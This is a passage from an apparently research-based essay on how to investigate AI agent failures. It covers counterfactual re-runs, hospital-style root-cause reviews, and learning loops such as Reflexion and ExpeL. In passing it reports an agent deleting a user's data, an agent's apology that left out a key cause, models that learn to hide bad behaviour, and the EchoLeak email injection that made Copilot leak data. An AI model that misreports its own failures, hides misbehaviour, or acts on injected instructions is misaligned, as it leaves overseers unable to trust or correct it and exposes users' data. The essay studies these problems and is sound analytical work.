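In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. An incident report that gives one root cause for such a run is misleading, even if the step it names contributed to the failure.

### Three ways to test a suspected cause

The DoVer system of Ma and colleagues tests a model's diagnosis by trying to fix the problem. It edits an instruction or plan at the suspected step, then lets the agents continue from there in three separate runs. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed. If the agents follow the edited instruction and still make little progress, the diagnosis counts as refuted.

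Ma and colleagues tested 234 diagnoses across three sets of web and research tasks. They validated 49, refuted 46 and partly validated 16. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One refuted diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and telling it to open the file again didn't help.

These results are unusually relevant to self-reports because GPT-4o both powered the failing agents and diagnosed their failures, although it read the logs in separate calls, as an outsider would. About half of the diagnoses that got a clear verdict were wrong. Ma and colleagues also gave the model the whole log and had it criticise and then revise its final answer, but this fixed none of 26 failed cases. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

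Three runs are also too few to rule out luck. If an agent would succeed 30% of the time without any edit, it has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three attempts. DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure, so lucky successes can look like evidence of a correct diagnosis. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a similar weakness because it tries several corrections at a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time anyway, at least one of five attempts would succeed by luck about 67% of the time.

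*REFLECT*, a method from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), replays a failed run with a correction for the suspected step. If the run then succeeds, the method uses that result to refine its choice of step. Its controls include a placebo message and corrections at the wrong step. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the agent recovered because of what the correction said or because any interruption would have made it reconsider.

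Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, needs no correction. It keeps the run fixed up to a step, has the model choose that step again, and lets the run continue. The difficulty is that redoing an early step also redoes every later step. In the sales example, redoing step 1 would often make the run succeed, because the agent would get another chance to read the dates correctly at step 3.

Shah picks the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference. With enough runs, that would be step 10 in the sales example, where the agent could still have investigated the mismatch. Step 10 is a sensible answer to when the failure became final, but it isn't the decisive error. It is useful for deciding where to put a last check before an agent finishes, but not for finding the original misunderstanding, which happened at step 3. Shah tested the method on small artificial models with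 known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is unknown.

### Cause, coincidence and a faithful copy

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run. The transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done without the suspected cause.

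For example, in one collection of agent runs that contained planted attacks, attacks that arrived through a service's response accounted for 84.9% of the unsafe actions. That share doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of task and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), which is consistent with no difference between this route and others.

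Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that investigators restore a saved state, change only the history the agent sees, and let the agent continue. They distinguish four kinds of change, and the table shows each one applied to the sales example.

| Change to the history | In the sales example | What a different outcome would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The note about dates is correct | The error in the note contributed to the failure |
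| Provenance swap | The same wrong note appears as a tool result | The agent treats the claim differently depending on its source |
| Placebo | Harmless text of the same length replaces the note | The content of the note mattered, and its length alone can't explain the failure |
| Counterfactual injection | The wrong note appears in a run that had been going well | The note can cause this failure in a run that would otherwise succeed |

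Changing the history works well here because reading a file doesn't change the project, but it is harder after a deletion. If the investigator removes the deletion from the conversation but leaves the folder missing, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restore the folder as well or go back to before the deletion.

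The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so that any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states and restored each one into a process with the same random seed as the live run. The restored states were identical to the originals by the usual check, which compares digital fingerprints of the saved data.

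The restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time. The simulator uses the next number from a random stream to determine whether a tool will fail, and the snapshot had not recorded the live run's position in that stream. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 matched.

Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of each state agreed every time. An investigator needs to compare a restored run with the live one, or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded commands. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and *Who&When Pro* don't report how often their restored runs pass such a comparison.

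The practical damage is uncertain. The final grade never changed in these tests because the script retried failed tools until they worked. A model might respond to an extra tool failure by changing its plan, but this experiment did not include a model. If both sets of runs start from the same restored copy, the comparison between them is still fair, but it may describe a slightly different situation from the incident.

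### The limits of re-running a failure

The most obvious limit is the number of runs required. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. Testing one claim in an incident report takes far fewer runs, perhaps 40 as in the sales example, but few developers will do even that after a small mistake. Developers also need to be able to reconstruct the failed run. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands and compared the results at every step, which worked for 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed each time.

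The model may not repeat its behaviour when given the same input. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the provider's servers process requests in varying batches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four repeated calls reproduced the earlier output, while all 34 repeated calls did on a system they controlled. An investigator using a hosted model therefore can't replay the exact decision that led to an incident, but can still compare success rates over many runs if the provider still offers the same version.

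The definition of the decisive error has a problem when several causes act together. Suppose an agent loses data because it skips a backup at step 2 and deletes the wrong folder at step 6. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss, so each looks fully responsible, but step 2 counts as the decisive error only because it came earlier. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average the effect of each step over every combination of the others. Here each step would get half. Incident reviewers handle such cases less formally by listing contributing factors.

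Causes are easier to miss when each is sufficient on its own. In the case of the deleted `outputs` folder, the outdated README and the similar folder names might each have been enough to make the agent delete the sensor data. If so, the agent would still delete the data when the investigator corrected only the README or renamed only the folder, so two careful experiments would seem to rule out both causes. The investigator would find the answer only by adding a set of runs with both changes together.

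## What incident-review practice requires of a report

A hospital can't re-run an operation with one thing changed to see whether the patient would have survived, so medicine and aviation have had to work out causes from records and testimony. Software companies have borrowed many of their methods. People wrote the rules for these reviews with human mistakes in mind, but much of what the rules require of a report also applies when an agent writes it.

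### How a hospital reviews a failure

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), short for "root cause analysis and action", is one of the fullest guides to incident review. After an accident, staff look after the patient, make the area safe and set aside the equipment involved. Within 72 hours they score the event for severity and likelihood to decide whether it needs a full review. A team of four to six people then draws up a timeline, notes its gaps, visits the scene, reads the relevant documents and interviews witnesses. The team compares what happened with what should have happened and looks for the reason for each difference. The review should finish within 45 days.

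Each corrective action gets a named person, a deadline and a measure. Some measures show whether staff carry out the action, and others show whether it works. For example, a hospital that changes how it supplies hand gel might watch 100 encounters between staff and patients and expect staff to use the gel in 95 of them. It might also look for a 20% fall in infections that staff pass on by touch. An agent's stored lesson needs the same two checks, because the agent could follow it every time and still repeat the failure.

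For an agent, setting aside the equipment involved in an incident would mean stopping the session and copying the transcript, rule files and project as they stand. This is urgent because an agent that rushes to repair the damage can overwrite the evidence.

### The agent as a witness

*RCA2* keeps the people involved in an event off the review team, though it describes interviewing them as usually vital. They may feel guilty and insist on excessive measures, or they may steer the team away from their own part in the event. Whether or not an agent can feel guilt, its report can have both faults, as when the PocketOS agent confessed to violating every principle but didn't mention the access token. An agent that diagnoses its own failure and writes the only report on it fills both the interviewee's and the reviewer's roles, which *RCA2* keeps separate.

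The guide's advice on interviews mostly suits agents too. Interviewers should speak to one witness at a time, expect the accounts to differ and weigh them against other evidence. They should begin with open questions and ask narrower ones later, which is sensible with a model because it may justify whatever a question assumes.

If a witness can't remember the details, the guide suggests asking what they normally do. This may help a nurse remember, but an agent would probably describe typical practice, and a reader could mistake that for a record of what it did.

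### Error as a starting point

*Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017) contrasts the old view that "human error" is the conclusion of an investigation with the new view that it is the starting point. Under the new view, investigators ask what in people's tools, tasks and surroundings made the error likely.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* applies similar thinking to software outages. A postmortem is a written record of an incident, its causes and the follow-up work. A blameless postmortem assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Google's reason for this approach is that people who expect punishment will hide problems.

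This reason may not apply to agents, but training can have a similar effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide bad behaviour. Training a model to avoid embarrassing admissions might likewise reduce the admissions without reducing the failures.

Google also argues that you can't "fix" people, but you can fix the systems around them. This is less true of agents, since a developer can retrain a model. But a user who has lost a folder usually can't, and can only change the files, permissions and backups.

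*RCA2* turns this approach into five rules for writing down a cause, adapted from a Federal Aviation Administration report on aircraft maintenance. One rule excludes vague negative words such as "careless", so Claude's explanation to William Baude would fail. Under two others, neither a human error nor a breach of procedure counts as a root cause, and the report has to say what led to it. An inquiry should therefore start from a statement like "I broke the rule" and find out what led to the breach.

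The guide's format links a cause to an effect and then to the event. In the invented case of the deleted `outputs` folder, suppose the harness also ran deletions without asking. A review might then produce these statements:

| Contributing factor | Causal statement | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale document | The README listed `outputs` as safe to delete, which made the agent more likely to treat sensor data as compiled files | The project's maintainers |
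| Broad permissions | The agent could delete any folder in the project, so a mistake about one folder could destroy data | Whoever configured the harness |
| Missing confirmation | The harness ran the command without asking, so nobody had a chance to notice the wrong name | The harness's developer or the user |
| No backup | The readings existed in one place, so a single deletion could destroy six months of data | The owner of the data |

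The agent mentions none of these in its apology. The missing backup explains why the deletion mattered so much, though not why the agent deleted the folder. The other three statements are still hypotheses, which counterfactual re-runs could test.

### The case against a single root cause

Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, rejects the idea of a root cause. Hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so one small fault rarely causes a disaster. An accident happens when several faults coincide, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Cook calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" and says it comes from a social need to blame something specific. *RCA2* also calls the term misleading, but keeps it because hospitals are used to it.

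*RCA2* gives an invented example of a near miss in which such faults combine. A patient walked into an MRI room with an oxygen cylinder, and the magnet pulled it through the air, where it narrowly missed a technician. The cylinder looked just like the safe ones the unit used, and the standard questions about metal objects didn't mention cylinders. The unit was short-staffed and running late, and the technician had to leave halfway through the questions. There was no metal detector at the door. A report that said only "the technician failed to check" would leave all of these faults uncorrected.

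Some causes, perhaps including the README and the similar folder names, are each sufficient alone, so Cook's claim that every contributing cause is necessary goes too far. This is another reason to keep looking after finding the first plausible cause.

Investigators often stop there anyway. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about software operations, suggests that engineers who are uncomfortable discussing failure want to get the investigation over with. Hindsight makes stopping easier, because the cause can look simple once people know the outcome.

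Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. People who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who didn't. Cook regards the bias as the main obstacle to accident investigation, since it makes warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time. With agents, an investigator may be able to counter it in a way that isn't possible with human witnesses, by giving a fresh session the log up to the moment before the deletion and asking what it would do next and why.

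The method of investigation can also determine which causes are found. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen, and that these causes then typically become the problems that get fixed. If an incident template for agents includes the question "Which instruction did you violate?", agents will report violated instructions and probably very few missing backups.

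### Whose problem was Amazon's outage?

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, gives two explanations. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause. It said an engineer had acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

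Based on that phrase, at least three groups could be responsible for the outage. If the agent's inference was the cause, the team that built the agent has to fix it. If the cause was the engineer's decision to trust that inference, the remedy is training or discipline. If the cause was the wiki, somebody has to maintain it. The phrase also leaves out the release process, which let one person's mistake reach millions of customers and may have contributed along with the other three.

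Amazon responded by requiring more senior engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes. A reviewer might catch the next piece of bad advice, but the wiki could still be out of date. In its commentary, Wharton blames the limits of language models and mostly recommends controls on AI. Lundberg and colleagues would expect roughly that from a lab that studies AI governance.

### Records for investigating an agent

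Ezell and colleagues adapt accident investigation to agents. One of their examples is aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which looks beyond the unsafe act to the conditions that preceded it, the supervision and the organisation. For agents they propose three classes of cause:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its standing prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools.
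- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a misleading document.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

Most apologies agents write describe cognitive errors. In this framework, those errors are the immediate causes of an incident, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. "I misunderstood which folder you meant" may be accurate but still leave out the factors that led to the misunderstanding.

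Investigators use the framework to generate hypotheses, and they need three kinds of record to test them. Activity logs should contain every input and output of the model and the software around it, along with the model's written reasoning. System documentation should identify the exact version and settings and list recent changes. Tool records should show what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

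Much of this information never enters the agent's context window. For example, an agent can't report that its developer changed the harness the day before unless it has been told. The model's written reasoning is relevant to all three classes of cause, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decisions.

Ezell and colleagues' main case study shows how much remains unknown without such records. EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They also couldn't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

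Full logs often contain private information, so one recommendation is to put redacted versions in the incident report and keep the complete logs for investigators. This won't always be possible, because some customers' agreements bar the AI company from storing their data. Without that data, a thorough investigation may be impossible.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, from 2025, asked signatories to report the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, along with a root cause analysis describing, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. According to Ezell and colleagues, the EU had not yet explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to base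 it on. The draft doesn't establish what companies must do now, and one developer's lost folder would probably not count as a serious incident anyway. Still, an apology that names only the agent's mistake would fall well short of what the draft asked for.

### Strong and weak fixes

*RCA2* says that choosing and carrying out corrective actions is the most important step in a review. It ranks these actions with a hierarchy that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. An action is stronger the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) gives the example of a patient who slid off a chair while nurses were washing him. The last column of the table applies the same ranking to the invented deletion.

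| Strength | After the fall | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Use a shower chair with secure straps | Allow the agent to delete files only in the folder for compiled files |
| Intermediate | Identify patients at risk of falling and provide extra staff | Have the harness display a folder's contents before deleting it |
| Weaker | Retrain nurses in the showering procedure | Add "look inside a folder before deleting it" to CLAUDE.md |

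Reminders, warnings, training and new policies are in the weaker group. *RCA2* accepts that they are often necessary but considers them unlikely to be enough alone, and asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review. A rule that an agent writes for itself is essentially a new policy. A harness can put that rule in front of the model at the start of every session, which a hospital can't do with a memo, but the model still has to follow it. An executable check is more like a tube that fits only the correct socket, although how well such checks work has to be measured.

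The hierarchy is widely used, but Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* that such rankings came largely from other industries and that hospitals use them with minimal empirical support. Cook writes that fixes also tend to make a system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail. For example, a ban on deletions could eventually fill the disk and stop the sensors from recording.

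### Lessons that stay on paper

Hospital investigations mostly recommend weak fixes. Lea and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of these investigations and extracted 4,579 recommendations. They could place 3,262 in the hierarchy, and only 223 of those (6.8%) were strong. Training was the most common recommendation, with 1,257 examples, while 16 recommendations were engineering controls, which physically prevent a mistake. They found 656 recommendations too vague to classify.

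In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a more recent sample of 300 Australian investigations of very serious incidents. They rated 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. Of the contributing factors, 47% concerned people, but that category includes the patient's own condition, so not all of these findings assign blame. Specialist investigators don't necessarily make stronger recommendations. *From safety science to operational reality* (2026) found that recommendations in 22 reports by England's national investigation body clustered at the weakest level.

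The choice of cause may explain some of this. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, noticed that when Hong Kong hospitals named staff behaviour as a root cause, they usually recommended re-educating staff or discussing the incident at a meeting. After one patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, the investigators blamed unclear verbal communication without explaining what had been unclear, and recommended telling other staff about the incident. An agent does much the same when it blames its own carelessness and resolves to be more careful.

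Even good recommendations may not be acted on. In *Investigating the investigations*, Brunton and Lawn (2026) interviewed 15 senior Australian health leaders, who described repetitive recommendations, poor monitoring and recurring incidents. In a survey of health staff reported in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025), the vast majority disagreed that hospitals reliably implement recommendations or that these lead to real improvements in safety.

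These are opinions, and better data are scarce. None of the eleven studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed reported comprehensively on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, local managers said that 84% of 277 implemented actions had made things better or much better, but managers may overrate their own hospitals' work.

The number of recommendations may be part of the problem. Macrae (2025) warns in *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* that too many can overwhelm the people who have to act on them. Agents could make this worse because they can easily write a new rule after every mistake.

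ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a society of healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting and audits to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months. An agent that writes "I've added a rule to CLAUDE.md" is reporting only that it has written the recommendation down.

### Letting a model write the draft

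The main argument for model-drafted incident reports is that people don't have time to write enough of them. Lea and colleagues report that hospital investigations took between 3 and 90 hours in the studies that gave a figure. *RCA2* estimates that near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they resemble, so reviewing them all by hand is rarely practical. A model could produce a timeline for each one in minutes. Google was automating part of this work in the days of Google+ by filling postmortems with data from the tools engineers had used during an incident. It also surveys its teams on whether writing postmortems involves too much tedious work.

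Google describes writing a postmortem as a learning opportunity for the whole company. Its engineers discuss old postmortems in reading clubs, and new recruits re-enact them in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. *RCA2* suggests rotating staff through review teams because taking part teaches them how accidents happen. If a company leaves all the writing to a model, its engineers might not understand their own system, even with a complete archive of postmortems.

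It is unclear how large that loss would be. Neither guide measures what people learn by writing a report compared with reading one, and there seems to be little published evidence on model-drafted reports in operations teams. A more immediate risk is that people will accept the cause given in a fluent draft before anyone has looked for others.

A reasonable compromise would be for a different model from the one that failed to assemble the timeline and link each entry to the log, while the people who run the system determine the causes and choose the corrective actions. They would still have to read the drafts. Google holds that an unreviewed postmortem might as well not exist, and a team that can generate a hundred drafts a week may have time to review only five.

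## Turning a failure into a written lesson

Agents that learn from their failures usually diagnose the cause and recommend a change in one step, whereas a hospital review team establishes the cause before it recommends anything. A model reads the transcript of a failed attempt and writes down what to do differently, and the harness saves the text. The agent can start using the lesson before anyone has checked the diagnosis.

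### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described a loop that later systems build on:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a pass or a fail. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a simple rule or another model.
3. After a failure, a model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try next.
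4. The harness stores this reflection. Memory usually holds only the latest one to three.
5. The harness resets the task, and the agent tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

In symbols, attempt $t$ produces a trajectory $\tau_t$, the evaluator $M_e$ gives it a score $r_t$, and the reflecting model $M_{sr}$ uses both, along with the memory $m_t$, to write a reflection $s_t$:

$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad s_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, m_t)$$

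Nothing in the loop tests whether $s_t$ names the true cause. The next score shows only whether the next attempt succeeded.

One of the paper's examples shows why that matters. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1, picks up the mug, walks to desk 2 and tries to switch on the lamp from there, which does nothing. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the next attempt, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

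Shinn and colleagues accept the agent's diagnosis that it failed because it did things in the wrong order, but it picked up the mug first both times, so the order can't have been the problem. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which helped only because the game resets to the same room, whereas a lesson from an incident usually has to apply in a different situation.

In 2023, Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The comparison favours Reflexion, which could write its own tests and revise its code, while GPT-4 answered only once. A smaller experiment on 50 hard Rust problems better separates the effects of tests and reflections. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no reflections, and 68% with both. With reflections but no tests it solved 52%, because it had no way to check whether its code was already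 correct and introduced errors by revising it. Each eight-point difference is only four problems.

The loop also depends on a good evaluator. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%). Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was neither improving nor writing helpful reflections.

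Some of the apparent learning may also be luck on a second try. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that agents without reflections never correctly answered a question they had previously failed. But when *VRL-Bench* (2026) repeated the test, the agent improved from 36% to 50% over five trials without reflections. With reflections, it scored one or two points higher in trials two to four, then finished at 49%.

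*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares reflection with starting afresh in small code models. Reflection scored 6.1 points lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the two methods tied for a 7-billion-parameter model, while reflection produced 2.5 times as much text. Models that saw their failed program tended to write nearly the same program again, and reflection reduced this tendency but didn't remove it.

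### From one task to a general rule

A Reflexion lesson is meant to help an agent retry the same task. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) sought rules that would help with tasks the agent had never seen, which is closer to the purpose of a rule file.

In ExpeL, an agent first works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry those it fails. This produces pairs of failed and successful runs on the same task. A model compares the runs in each pair and also looks for common patterns in successful runs on different tasks. As it does so, it edits a list of rules by adding, rewriting, upvoting or downvoting them. A new rule starts with a count of two, gains a point for each upvote or rewrite, and loses one for each downvote. A rule is removed when its count reaches zero.

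For each new task, the agent's prompt contains the whole list of rules, along with transcripts of similar tasks it has solved. One rule was to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. With that rule, the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners first, instead of searching drawers and cabinets as it had before. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, ExpeL raised success from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld.

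ExpeL uses reflections to help the agent succeed, but leaves them out when it writes the rules. When Zhao and colleagues included them, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, barely above the result with no learning. They suggest that some reflections contained hallucinations and misled the model that wrote the rules. They didn't check the reflections, but the drop is a good reason not to base general rules on an agent's account of a failure.

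Comparing two runs is probably safer than interpreting one, though it still involves guesswork. Each stage of Reflexion and ExpeL relies on an assumption about the diagnosis:

| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reflexion writes a reflection | The model can find the mistake from the transcript and the score |
| Reflexion retries the task | Acting on the reflection would have prevented the failure |
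| ExpeL compares a failed run with a successful one | The difference the model notices is the one that mattered |
| ExpeL writes a general rule | The same cause operates in other tasks |
| ExpeL votes on its rules | Later runs will expose a false rule |

The voting is a weak safeguard. ExpeL prompts the model to downvote a rule that contradicts or duplicates another, so a false rule that conflicts with nothing else on the list may keep its two points.

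In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran ExpeL with a recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found a false rule of this kind. According to the rule, an ALFWorld lamp task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. But in one of the runs the rule was based on, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the game ended only when the agent picked it up. An agent with the rule in memory switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished and failed. Without the rule, it solved the task. This version of ExpeL had learned only from successful runs, so it can also be unclear which steps mattered in a success.

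### A mug remembered as a tomato

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines what happens when a false reflection stays in memory. In what the paper calls memory confabulation, an agent stores a false account of a task or failure and keeps acting on it, even though it sees the correct task again at the start of every attempt. The main evidence comes from old Reflexion logs, in which GPT-3.5 had up to 15 trials at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

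To find agents that were stuck, they measured how often each one repeated itself. For a memory $M$ with reflections $r_0, r_1, \ldots$, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \geq 1,\ \exists j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \geq 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

Here sim compares two texts character by character and runs from 0 to 1. The formula counts the reflections that nearly copy an earlier one and divides by the number that could have. Suppose an agent writes five reflections while trying to put a clean plate in the fridge (the example is invented):

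| | Reflection | Highest similarity to an earlier one | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_0$ | I looked for the plate in the wrong cabinet. | | |
| $r_1$ | I forgot to wash the plate first. | 0.5 | No |
| $r_2$ | I looked for the plate in the wrong drawer. | 0.9 | Yes |
| $r_3$ | I looked for the plate in the wrong cabinets. | 0.99 | Yes |
| $r_4$ | The fridge was closed. | 0.4 | No |

Two of the four later reflections are repeats, so the rate is 2/4 = 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen at 0.5 or above, so this one just qualifies. The rate measures repetition, not falsehood, so an agent that kept repeating a correct diagnosis would score 1, while one that invented a new excuse every time would score 0. Comparing characters is also crude, since $r_2$ counts as a repeat even though it attributes the failure to a different piece of furniture.

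Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 (32%) had frozen memories. These took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and the rank correlation between the rate and the number of trials was 0.808. Part of that correlation follows from how the rate is measured, because an agent that succeeds after a single reflection has had no chance to repeat itself.

None of the 121 reflections in the frozen memories named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections described a tomato and a microwave. In other tasks, it remembered the destination correctly but named the wrong object.

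Checking whether a reflection names the object in its task is a rough test of whether the reflection is false. "I should have opened the other drawer" could be a correct diagnosis but would fail because it doesn't name the object. The Reflexion agent that blamed the order of mug and lamp would pass because it named the mug, even if its diagnosis was wrong. Still, an agent with the right task in mind seems unlikely to write 14 reflections about a tomato.

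### Removing the memory

Frozen reflections might be a symptom of hard tasks instead of a cause of failure. To check, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5, wiping the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial that had taken seven and eight trials with reflections. It did not solve the other 14 within the limit of ten trials. They conclude that the memories had done harm in the two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond the model's ability either way.

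The two quick successes are suggestive but could be luck, since the study reports only one series of attempts per task. Reflexion's memory is also empty on a first attempt, so it can't help there.

The conclusion about the other 14 has a bigger problem, because the study lists all 16 tasks as unsolved in the original logs but also gives the average number of trials the agent took to solve them. Its per-task trial counts range from 2 to 14 and add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. An agent that failed all 15 trials of a task would presumably have written about 15 reflections on it, not two or three.

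If the counts are labeled correctly, the agent solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten trials despite its frozen memory, but failed ten of those 12 without memory. That would mean memory helped far more often than it hurt. Dixit and colleagues took the logs from Reflexion's public repository, so someone could check this.

### Pass or fail

Dixit and colleagues blame the feedback. A pass-or-fail signal doesn't show which step went wrong, so the model fills the gap with a plausible story. A failed unit test, by contrast, identifies an input for which the code gave the wrong output. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs:

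| Tasks | Feedback | Frozen | What "frozen" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | At least half of later reflections were repeats |
| WebShop | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | At least half of later reflections were repeats |
| HotpotQA | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%) | No correct answer in seven trials |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | At least half of later reflections were repeats |

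The HotpotQA figure measures failure rather than repetition, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. The other figures fit the explanation, but shopping and programming differ in many ways besides their feedback.

Vague feedback also can't explain the tomato. It could leave an agent unsure why it failed to put the mug in the coffee machine, but not which object the task involved, because the task description mentioned the mug every time. Reflexion's prompt for ALFWorld includes two worked examples, and the model may have copied details from text about another task, but Dixit and colleagues didn't test this.

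### Extracting the failed steps by program

In their remedy, a short program does part of the diagnosis instead of the model. It searches the transcript for actions that produced the message "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating. The reflection prompt then gives the model the task and a list of these failed actions, with instructions to explain each one and write a new plan. For the mug task, the list might include an attempt to put the mug in the coffee machine and the game's response.

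With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, including the two it had also solved with no memory. In the third, it had kept looking for an object in the wrong place because of its earlier reflections, and the list of failed actions apparently helped it look elsewhere.

The increase to 86% is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the new prompt also restates the task and asks for exact object names. Those changes could produce most of the improvement without the list of failures. A fair control would restate the task and leave out the list. The transcript also already contained "Nothing happens", so the old reflections left out evidence that the model had.

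On the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories, a similar program extracted the failing test and the type of error. Every new reflection mentioned the error type, but the agent still solved two of the four problems. It failed one that it had previously solved, and it solved another for the first time on its first attempt, before it had written any reflection.

Failure to name the object may also be mostly a problem with an old model. When Dixit and colleagues ran ordinary Reflexion with GPT-4o mini, which is also old now, all 142 reflections named the right object. The agent still solved only 2 of the 16 tasks, so an agent can know what its task is and still store a useless lesson. In one task, it copied the numbered planning style of its reflections into its commands, which the game couldn't parse.

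### Reflection quality in newer models

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models' diagnoses more directly. They collected 1,821 recorded runs from text games, shopping and travel planning. Two models marked the failures that mattered most, and a human expert settled their disagreements. Other models then had to recognise that something had gone wrong, find the steps involved and explain the mistake.

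GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, got all three right in fewer than 30% of runs. Wrong diagnoses were the largest source of error, while the models missed a failure entirely in only about 6% of runs.

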